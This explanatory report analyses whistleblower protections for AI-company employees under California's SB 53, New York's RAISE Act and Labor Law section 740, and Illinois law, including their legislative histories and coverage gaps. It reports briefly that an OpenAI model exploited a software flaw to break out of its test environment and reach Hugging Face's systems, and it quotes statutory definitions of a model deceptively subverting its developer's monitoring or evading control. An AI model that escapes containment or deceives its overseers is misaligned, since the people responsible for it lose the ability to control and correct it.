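# Whistleblower protections for AI employees in California, New York and Illinois, and the role of leaks in AI accountability

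## What counts as whistleblowing, and how does it differ from a leak?

Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger at one's workplace to someone who can act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or a prosecutor. Leaking is giving non-public company information to a journalist or the public without permission. The two overlap when an employee leaks a document to expose a danger, but their legal consequences in the United States are very different. Statutes forbid employers to punish employees for certain reports, called protected disclosures. Someone who goes to a newspaper usually has no such protection, however good the reason.

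People at companies developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often know of failed tests, security breaches or abandoned safety promises before outsiders do. Three states have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and Illinois enacted its AI Safety Measures Act in July 2026, effective 1 January 2027. Each state also has an older whistleblower law that applies across industries and provides much of an AI employee's protection.

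### At-will employment

Most American employees work "at will", which means either side may end the job at any time. Unless a contract or union agreement provides otherwise, the employer can dismiss someone without a good reason and without explaining why. Legislatures have made exceptions to this rule one by one. An employer may not dismiss someone because of race or religion, for example, or for trying to organise a union. Whistleblower laws add another forbidden reason for dismissal.

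A whistleblower therefore has no general right to keep the job. The employer may still dismiss that person for poor work or in a round of layoffs, but the law prohibits retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm because of the protected disclosure. Disputes tend to be about the employer's motive, which the employee has to infer. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, who lost her job in January 2026 within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her objections played no part and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. These facts do not show which account is right.

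### The four questions in every whistleblower law

A whistleblower law has to define who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what standard their belief must meet. A worker who meets three of these requirements but not the fourth can lose all protection.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry but not contractors, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the legal research institute LawAI. This exclusion matters at AI companies, which often hire contractors to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). The section protects reports of violations of law. New York's general law also covers contractors and reports of dangers to public health or safety.

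Section 1102.5 protects reports to a public agency (including the police), to the employee's superiors, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects testimony to a public body holding an inquiry, but it does not list journalists as recipients.

The standard of belief determines whether a whistleblower who is mistaken is still protected. Section 1102.5 requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation. The employee need not be right, but needs grounds that would persuade a sensible person in the same position. "Good faith" is an easier test to meet, because it requires only an honest belief, even one with weak grounds. SB 53 uses both standards. LawAI points out that good faith is enough to use the anonymous reporting channel the Act requires inside the largest companies, but the Act's ban on retaliation protects only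 employees with reasonable cause. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose anonymity, be punished and have no claim under that part of the Act.

### Five kinds of disclosure

Journalists tend to call anyone who speaks about an AI company a whistleblower. They use the term for at least five different acts, and the same memo could be involved in all of them.

An internal report goes to a manager, a safety team, a company hotline or the board. Confidential information stays inside the company, so the employee does not break a secrecy agreement. The people who receive the report can often fix the problem fastest, but they may also have caused it.

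A report to government takes information outside the company, to an attorney general or an agency, and is the classic protected disclosure. It is not publication, and the public may never hear of it. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for example, exempts the reports that safety staff make under the Act from the state's public records law.

An employee who leaks to a journalist usually wants publicity, and the journalist has no power to order anyone to act. The employee has probably broken a confidentiality agreement and, in an at-will job, can lawfully be fired for it. Many states have shield laws that let journalists refuse to name their sources in legal proceedings. These laws may keep the employee's name out of court, but they don't protect the employee's job if the company works out who talked. Many leaks, such as the disclosure of a product launch date, have nothing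 to do with wrongdoing and so are not whistleblowing.

Public resignations and open letters are harder to classify, because they need not reveal anything confidential. *Out of control*, by the whistleblower support organisation Blueprint for Free Speech, reports on an AI researcher who quit in 2026, warning of an existential risk to humanity. Such a statement can consist entirely of opinion, in which case the main legal obstacle is the non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign one.

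Finally, AI companies invite outside organisations to test their models, and some employees talk to these evaluators as part of their work. These employees have permission to share non-public information, so they are not leaking, and they need not be alleging any wrongdoing. But the company and the employee may disagree about the limits of that permission. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this, according to "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (Associated Press, October 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking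 out. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the episode exposed the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. It also exposes a gap between the legal categories, because an employee in such a dispute may not have made the kind of report that a whistleblower statute describes. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect the evaluators themselves from retaliation either.

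### Why AI is a hard case for older laws

Most whistleblower laws developed around conduct that other laws already prohibited, such as fraud, pollution and unsafe workplaces. An employee who saw falsified accounts could point to the rule against falsifying them. No such rule covers many of the harms that AI researchers fear. A company may break no law by training a model that can escape its test environment, or even by releasing it after weak testing.

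Sayidali and colleagues describe a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which an OpenAI model exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body beforehand. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers generally concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws require the disclosure to concern a violation of law, though New York's does not.

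The older approach has the advantage that a court can compare a company's conduct with the text of a statute. Danger is a matter of judgement, on which well-informed engineers may disagree, and an employer who could never discipline anyone for a mistaken forecast of disaster would have a legitimate complaint. Sayidali and colleagues answer that the "substantial and specific" test has been part of federal law for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. That record is good evidence that judges can apply the test, but weaker evidence about AI, where the danger may be a rough probability of a failure that nobody has yet seen.

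Legislators can close the gap by protecting reports of danger as well as reports of illegality, or by making more of the worrying conduct illegal so that existing whistleblower law applies to it. California did both in SB 53. The Act protects some employees who report a danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. It also bars the companies it covers from making materially false statements about such risks, and requires the largest of them to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A broken safety promise can therefore violate state law. These new duties probably help more people than the protection for reporting danger, because any employee, including one with no safety role, can report a violation to the authorities under section 1102.5.

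### The Right to Warn letter

AI employees publicly described the gap more than a year before California acted. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

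The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the capabilities and risks of their systems, have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They said employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help, they wrote, because these "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

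They addressed four requests to the companies rather than to legislators. State law has since met some of them in part.

They wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to stop using vested financial benefits to punish employees. SB 53 bars contracts that would prevent safety staff from reporting serious dangers or violations of the Act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people in charge inside the company. It also bars contracts that would stop those employees from making a disclosure that section 1102.5 protects. The Act does not cancel a promise not to criticise the company in public.

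The signatories also asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. California came closest to meeting this request. The Act requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. However, it does not provide for an independent organisation or mention former employees, who made up eight of the 13 signatories. LawAI also doubts that the channel would be anonymous, because few people may have access to it and a company could probably work out who had used it. The Act does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to do so.

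The signatories also asked for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Such a culture is hard to require by law, and California protected only concerns raised with officials and superiors.

The signatories' boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. But according to LawAI, California's SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

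New York's general law already covered reports of dangers and protected contractors when the letter appeared, so the state had less to add on those points. Illinois has followed California in limiting the AI-specific protections in its new Act to employees who handle the risk of serious incidents.

### Which companies the AI laws cover

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

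These thresholds determine employees' protections under SB 53, because its whistleblower rules apply to frontier developers and only large ones must run an anonymous reporting channel. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to the present figure during debate on the bill, in response to opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York uses the same computing threshold as California, while the European Union's is ten times lower, at 10^25 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

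Published counts of the companies above these thresholds conflict, and some are out of date. LawAI found in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were the only publicly known frontier developers, and that only OpenAI was a large one. An undated article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, puts the number at five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article states that no existing model reaches the computing threshold, which cannot be right. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed it in February 2025, and projected from the trend that about 30 models would pass it by the start of 2027.

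The disagreement arises because developers seldom publish how much computing power a model took, and SB 53 creates no public register of the companies it covers. For now, the developers' own conduct is a better guide. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how its practices align with the California Act, and the website TensorFeed reports that Anthropic issued a compliance document for SB 53 in December 2025, so it is reasonable to treat both as large frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft easily exceed the revenue threshold because the whole corporate group's revenue counts. Their status therefore depends on computing totals, which outsiders can only estimate.

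The definitions may also change. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed the choice of companies as an open decision in November 2026. Employees whose company falls below the thresholds are not protected by the AI-specific rules, but they are still protected by section 1102.5, which has no computing or revenue threshold.

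## What does California protect?

An employee of an AI company in California has two possible sources of protection. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of law. Sections 1107 to 1107.2, added by SB 53, protect only "covered employees" of frontier developers, roughly the staff who deal with serious safety risks. Those employees can report certain dangers even when the company has broken no law. Both sets of rules govern only employment under California law, as LawAI notes, so a researcher in a San Francisco company's London office may have neither protection.

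### Reporting a violation

Any employee can use section 1102.5 to report a developer's breach of its duties under SB 53. An accountant could tell the state attorney general that a frontier developer had published a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A software engineer could report that a large developer had departed from its own safety framework, or had rewritten the framework without publishing its reasons. In section 1107.1, the California Legislature expressly preserved the right of employees outside the covered group to report violations of SB 53. Those violations include breaches of the whistleblower rules, such as a large developer's failure to set up the anonymous reporting channel.

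Employees can also report accidents indirectly. Developers must notify the state of a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days. LawAI reasons that an employee with reasonable cause to think the company has not done so can report that failure and, in doing so, the incident itself. This gives companies an incentive to tell staff when they have notified the state.

The ban on false statements does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An employee who knows that a company's false statement was an honest and understandable mistake would struggle to argue that they were reporting a violation.

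### Who is a covered employee?

The Act defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It lists no job titles and does not specify how much of the job this responsibility must take up. Much depends on the meaning of "critical safety incident", which the Labor Code defines as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine its outputs), or alters or steals them, and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property.
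- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Three of these events involve actual harm, but covered employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. The whistleblower sections use "critical safety incident" only to identify who is covered. The harm in those three events has caused some confusion about the law. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the bill's final weeks, reported, contrary to the text, that the Act generally protects employees only after a safety problem has led to injury or death. When the newspaper asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, whether the law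 covered warnings before harm occurs, he replied, "I think it would be before or after," which is correct for catastrophic risks.

The number of people the definition covers is much harder to determine. LawAI describes a broad reading in which anyone with some responsibility for information security counts as addressing the risk of stolen model weights, so a substantial share of a company's staff could qualify. On the narrowest reading, only safety team members who work on catastrophic risk would qualify. LawAI thinks the broad wording favours covering most employees whose work relates to safety in some way, but expects that courts may have to decide.

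A small difference between SB 53's two definitions of a critical safety incident supports the broad reading. In the Business and Professions Code, which contains developers' duties, an attack on model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Labor Code also counts attacks that result in property damage or loss. A company may therefore have no duty to report a theft of weights that costs a customer money, while an engineer responsible for preventing such thefts is still a covered employee. It is less clear whether losing the weights is itself a loss of property. The Business and Professions Code defines property to include intangible property, but that definition applies only to its own chapter, and the Labor Code has none. If the weights count as property, almost everyone who guards them is covered.

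### What is a catastrophic risk?

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if they have reasonable cause to believe that it exists and stems from a catastrophic risk. The danger has to meet every part of the definition of that risk.

There must be "a foreseeable and material risk" that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to serious harm. The model must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause property losses above $1 billion. A fall in the value of shares does not count towards the billion. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

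- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk may meet the numerical threshold even if the most likely outcome falls below it, because the threshold applies to what might happen. Suppose an employee thinks a model that escaped control would most likely injure about 20 people, but sees a real chance that it would injure 200. That chance may be a material risk of more than 50 casualties. The Act sets no minimum probability, so a court would have to decide how small a chance can still be "material".

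The other conditions are stricter. LawAI says that a model threatening hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times might not meet the condition of a single incident. It also reads the cyberattack provision as excluding attacks that a human directs, however large. Protection is also doubtful for an employee who reports a danger that would cost money but hurt nobody. The danger could meet the definition of catastrophic risk through the billion-dollar threshold, but the employee would still have to show a danger to "public health or safety".

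The Act excludes some risks, including those from information a model provides that is available in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model, and those where a model causes harm in combination with other software but did not materially contribute to it. The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" could affect many more employees, since the US Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. An employee on a military project may therefore find it hard to tell whether a danger comes from the government's activity, which is excluded if lawful, or from the company's own work on the model.

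The two codes also differ in the models they cover. The Business and Professions Code defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, those above the Act's computing threshold, while the Labor Code refers to foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of any size. Wiener told legislators that this was deliberate and that the whistleblower protections "do apply to smaller models as well", according to CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The employer must still be a frontier developer, so a safety researcher at OpenAI could report a danger from one of its small models, but someone at a start-up that has only trained small models could not rely on these sections.

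### Who can receive the report?

Section 1107.1 protects a report to the attorney general, to a federal authority, to a person with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Section 1102.5 allows a wider range of recipients. An employee may report a violation to any public agency, or to a colleague with authority to investigate it, even if that colleague is not a covered employee. An employee reporting a danger that breaks no law therefore has to choose the recipient more carefully than one reporting a violation. Employees could easily send a warning of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services by mistake, because developers send their own incident reports there, but the office is not on the list of recipients for employees' warnings. An in-house lawyer could also be the wrong recipient,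 if they are neither the employee's superior nor a covered employee.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether "attorney general" means California's or the federal one. The ambiguity matters little, because the US attorney general would qualify as a federal authority either way. Luskin and LawAI both raise the more serious question of whether members of Congress count as a "federal authority", a term the Act does not define.

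Covered employees may also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. It has a confidentiality requirement, although LawAI criticises the external channels for lacking one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, explains that officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential, but only during their initial review. This requirement comes from the hotline law, not from SB 53. SB 53 allows the attorney general to pass employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The attorney general must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security when doing so, but the Act does not mention the risk to the employee.

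### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53. The company must update the reporter each month on the status of the investigation and what it has done in response. To do this without learning who the reporter is, the company needs a two-way messaging system.

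Each quarter, the company must show its officers and directors the reports and its responses to them. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, though the Act does not expressly forbid sharing it. The quarterly rule makes it harder for a middle manager to hide a warning or for a director to claim later that nobody had told the board.

The Act does not define "reasonable". LawAI worries that a company could put its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, in charge of the channel, or an executive who might be the subject of a complaint. It is also unclear whether staff outside the covered group will have access. LawAI argues that if they do, section 1102.5 protects them when they report a violation through the channel, because the people running it have the authority to investigate.

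An employee could meet the standard of belief for using the channel but not the one for protection against retaliation. Suppose a safety researcher sees one strange test result and honestly concludes that a model is concealing a dangerous ability. Good faith is enough to use the channel. But if a manager works out who sent the report and demotes the researcher, the ban on retaliation applies only if the researcher had reasonable cause for the belief, and a court might find that one odd result was not enough. The report might also be unprotected because of who received it. Section 1107.1 protects internal reports to superiors and to covered employees, and the channel's staff may be neither. A court could still protect reports to them, because the Act calls for liberal interpretation in light of its purposes, but an employee with a serious concern would be safer repeating it to a manager or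 the attorney general.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must tell covered employees about their rights. It can keep a notice posted in each workplace, give an equivalent notice to new covered staff and send one periodically to those who work remotely. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. A company that chooses annual notices must decide which employees it considers covered. An employee who has acknowledged one would have useful evidence in a later dispute that the company considered them covered.

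### Three workers, three discoveries

Suppose a security engineer, a pre-training researcher and a contracted red-teamer all work for the same large frontier developer. The engineer protects the model's weights, the researcher works on the first and largest stage of training, and the red-teamer attacks the finished model to find dangerous behaviour. Each reports a discovery to the California attorney general and has reasonable cause to believe it. Two of the discoveries are risks from a model that might evade the company's control, and the company has broken no law by creating those risks.

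| | A risk to 40 people at most | A risk to 60 people in one incident | A false statement in the published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security engineer** | No protection | Probably protected under section 1107.1 | Protected under section 1102.5, and probably under section 1107.1 |
| **Pre-training researcher** | No protection | Doubtful | Protected under section 1102.5 |
| **Contracted red-teamer** | No protection | No protection, unless a court treats the red-teamer as an employee | No protection, unless a court treats the red-teamer as an employee |

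The risk to 40 people is too small for section 1107.1, and section 1102.5 does not apply because the company has broken no law. The engineer could lose their job for a warning that turned out to be correct. Section 1107.1 would protect the engineer if they had reasonable cause to believe that more than 50 people were at risk, even if a later investigation found that the number was 40.

Whether the engineer is protected when reporting the risk to 60 people depends on the definition of a covered employee. Guarding model weights fits that definition well, while an engineer who looked after office laptops would have a weaker case. The pre-training researcher's main job is to make the model more capable, which doesn't obviously count as "assessing, managing, or addressing" risk. A researcher who also checks for dangerous abilities during training has a much stronger case. Otherwise, the researcher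 might look for a violation connected with the danger. If the company's framework promised an assessment of this kind of risk and the company skipped it, any employee can report that failure.

The false statement is the easiest case for both employees, if it is material and concerns catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, or its compliance with the framework. An exaggerated claim about the model's energy efficiency would not qualify.

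The red-teamer may know more about the danger than either of them but has the least protection. LawAI suggests that contractors who work full time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that they are really employees. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, also think a good lawyer could argue that the Act covers some contractors. A freelancer hired for a two-week test is unlikely to win that argument.

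### How the bill became narrower

SB 53 began mainly as a whistleblower bill, with a plan for a public computing cluster. The March 2025 version protected every employee of a company that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. They could report a "critical risk" or false statements about how the company managed such risks. A critical risk had to involve a threat to more than 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded no timely opposition.

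By July the bill had grown. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, describes protections for employees and contractors. The bill also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside evaluators from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities. Its definition of that risk included harm from a single incident or a "scheme, or course of conduct", and covered models that helped a human carry out a cyberattack.

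The bill changed most in early September, in the last weeks of the session. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments on 2 and 5 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September version, still refers to "employees and contractors". By then the casualty threshold had fallen from 100 people to 50. The 5 September amendments introduced the category of covered employees and removed contractors. The enacted text also lacks the protection for outside evaluators, the broader wording on courses of conduct and the reference to assisting a cyberattack.

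In a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". It said this would leave third parties such as red-teamers and auditors without protection. The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 29 September.

It is less clear who asked for the narrower group. The best account comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy organisation that co-sponsored the bill. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi partly agreed, saying that if too many people are protected, the number who might use the protections unfairly "goes really high". Adam Billen, also of Encode, told the September hearing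 that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders.

Neither man named a company that had requested this change. Wiener's staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Wiener said he could not recall the details, and the Senate Rules Committee released letters about the bill but no direct communications with his office. Anthropic publicly supported the final bill and described its whistleblower protections as "clear" in its letter, but this is not evidence that it asked for them to be narrower.

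TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still objected after the amendments. In a joint letter, they argued that California already had robust whistleblower law and should not rewrite it for one industry. They said existing law gave employers and employees a clear standard because it protected reports of illegal conduct, whereas researchers might disagree about what counted as a "specific and substantial danger". They also cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, which protects people who report unsafe working conditions. These laws would not have helped an employee worried about a lawful danger to the public, which is the case the new rules address. Their complaint about vagueness is stronger, and the bill's critics on the other side share it.

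### Is the narrower law good enough?

Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that the law leaves out many well-qualified people and sets an unprecedented bar for those it covers. She objects that employees need more than a good-faith belief, which she says departs from standard whistleblower law. This requirement is less unusual than she suggests, since section 1102.5 already required reasonable cause, a standard LawAI considers friendly to whistleblowers.

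The 50-person threshold is harder to defend. LawAI finds no precedent for it and notes that New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to predict so much damage. Rosenberg overstates the legal test, because an employee needs reasonable grounds and does not have to prove the number. But employees must decide whether to speak before a court has judged whether their grounds are reasonable. An employee who thinks a model could kill 30 people, and might kill more, would have good reason to hesitate.

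Defenders of limiting protection to safety staff argue that these employees are best placed to judge the dangers, so their reports will be better informed. LawAI counts this as an advantage of the law. Their expertise is a good reason for officials to give their reports more weight, but a weaker reason to leave other employees unprotected, because a pre-training researcher may be the first to notice that a model has acquired a dangerous ability. The same argument supports protecting red-teamers and outside evaluators, who are excluded even though their job is to look for such problems.

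Section 1107.1 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not disclosure to a newspaper or a competitor. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. Companies' fear for their trade secrets is still reasonable. Extending the same protection to more employees would carry some risk of careless or malicious reports, but it would not give those employees permission to publish what they know.

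Wiener's main defence of the law is that it lets employees report an unsafe practice that breaks no rule. He said this was the first such protection he knew of. The San Francisco Public Press found earlier examples in federal aviation, car and rail safety laws, and in California's own law for health care workers, but the protection was new for most AI employees in California. Ganz and Koch welcome the rights as "unprecedented", although they think the law puts too much of the burden of early warning on individuals. Developers must report serious incidents, but they have no general duty to tell the state about a specific danger before it causes harm. Covered employees can report such a danger to the state, at some risk to their careers.

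That right is more useful if someone can act on the warning. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier laboratory had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They give no sample size, so the result may reflect only a few people's views. The attorney general's office announced that it was hiring an AI expert. From 2027, it must also give the Legislature and the governor an annual anonymized report on the covered employees' reports it has reviewed.

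## What do New York and Illinois protect?

New York and Illinois have both passed AI safety laws that closely follow California's SB 53 and take effect on 1 January 2027. Of the two, only the Illinois law contains whistleblower rules. In each state, however, an older whistleblower law provides most of the protection and covers people and dangers that SB 53 leaves out.

### How New York's AI law lost its whistleblower section

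Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act on 27 March 2025. His original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from preventing or punishing employee warnings to the company or the state attorney general about an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Employees were protected if they had reasonable cause to believe the risk existed, even if the company was not breaking any law.

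The New York bill's whistleblower section covered employees in general, including corporate officers. It also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical harm. California and Illinois apply the same words to employees, which excludes most of them.

Lawmakers removed the employee section before both chambers passed the bill in June 2025, as the New York State Senate's text of the passed bill shows. The Senate first amended the bill on 3 June, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *S 6953* (2025), so lawmakers removed the section either then or in a second amendment before the vote.

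Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor, explained that his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the section, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). The protection had been one of the bill's main aims. When Bores announced the bill, he listed not firing employees who flag risks as one of four things AI laboratories needed to do.

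Governor Kathy Hochul's later rewrite of the bill therefore did not remove the section. Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators then bargained for some stronger terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, as BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records.

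The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident but none of California's whistleblower rules. It does not define a covered employee, forbid retaliation or require an anonymous reporting channel. It requires a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to set up a way for any member of the public, including employees, to report a critical safety incident, but it does not protect employees who do so. It leaves rights under other laws intact.

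### What section 740 protects

AI workers in New York therefore depend on section 740 of the Labor Law. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal information site, an employer may not retaliate against an employee who discloses one of its activities, policies or practices to a supervisor or a public body. The employee must reasonably believe that the activity breaks a law, rule or regulation, or that it poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Either ground is enough, so the section also protects employees who report dangers that break no law.

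The law has applied in this form since 26 January 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. Before then, courts routinely dismissed claims when the violation did not create a specific danger to public health, according to a 2025 decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. Someone fired for reporting tax evasion, for example, could have no claim.

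The change matters for the RAISE Act because many breaches would not directly endanger anyone. Once the Act is in force, employees will be able to report a misleading statement about a company's safety framework, or a failure to notify the state of an incident on time, without showing that the breach put anyone at risk. They may already be able to report breaches of California's SB 53. Section 740 defines a law as any "federal, state or local" statute and does not limit this to New York's, though a court could read the phrase more narrowly.

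Section 740 sets no minimum number of casualties for a danger to qualify. The employee does not have to be right, but the belief must be reasonable and the danger must be "specific", which the section does not define. A tester who got a model to explain how to make a particular poison could point to something specific. A researcher who thinks the company is developing powerful models too quickly to control them would find that much harder.

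The law protects employees whether or not the disclosure falls within their job duties. This helps safety staff, whose employer might otherwise argue that reporting problems was part of their job and not whistleblowing. The law also protects employees who object to or refuse to take part in an activity that meets either test. For example, an engineer could refuse to work on a lawful release that they reasonably believed posed a substantial and specific danger to the public.

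### Who counts as an employee in New York?

Section 740 now covers former employees and many independent contractors. The earlier definition of "employee", reproduced in Thomson Reuters' *Old Labor Law Section 740* (2021), included neither group. Most signers of the Right to Warn letter were former employees, and section 740 now forbids a company to retaliate against former employees by harming their current or future employment.

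A contractor qualifies only if they are an individual whose work furthers the employer's business and they are not an employer themselves. This includes a freelance red-teamer but not the owner of a testing firm with its own staff.

It is less clear whether section 740 protects the testing firm's staff. The section covers disclosures about the practices "of the employer", and these workers' employer is the testing firm. If a tester warned the authorities about an AI company's model and the testing firm fired the tester to keep that client happy, the firm could argue that the warning was not about its own practices.

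### Who can receive the report in New York?

Inside the company, the report must go to a supervisor, meaning anyone with authority to direct the employee's work or a manager with authority to correct the violation in question. Because the second part of that definition mentions only violations, an employee reporting a danger that breaks no law would be safest telling someone in their own chain of command.

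Outside the company, New York's section 740 protects reports to many public bodies, including Congress, any state legislature, elected local bodies, courts, juries, regulators, prosecutors, police and executive departments. Members and employees of legislatures also count, so a New York researcher could brief an aide to a US senator. In California, it is unclear whether members of Congress are a "federal authority" that can receive a covered employee's warning.

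### Telling the employer first

Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to bring the problem to a supervisor's attention, and must give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct it. Otherwise section 740 does not protect the disclosure. The employee can skip this step in five situations:

- There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
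- The employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or some other concealment.
- The activity could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor.
- The employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to someone.
- The employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the activity and will not correct it.

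The last exception would help a safety researcher whose managers have seen the test results and decided to release the model anyway. The exception about minors could cover an employee who fears that a chatbot is encouraging teenagers to harm themselves.

The exception for imminent danger is less reliable than the other four, which depend on what the employee reasonably believes or what could reasonably be expected. It applies only where "there is" such a danger, so an employee who reasonably but wrongly thought that disaster was days away might find that they should have gone to a supervisor first.

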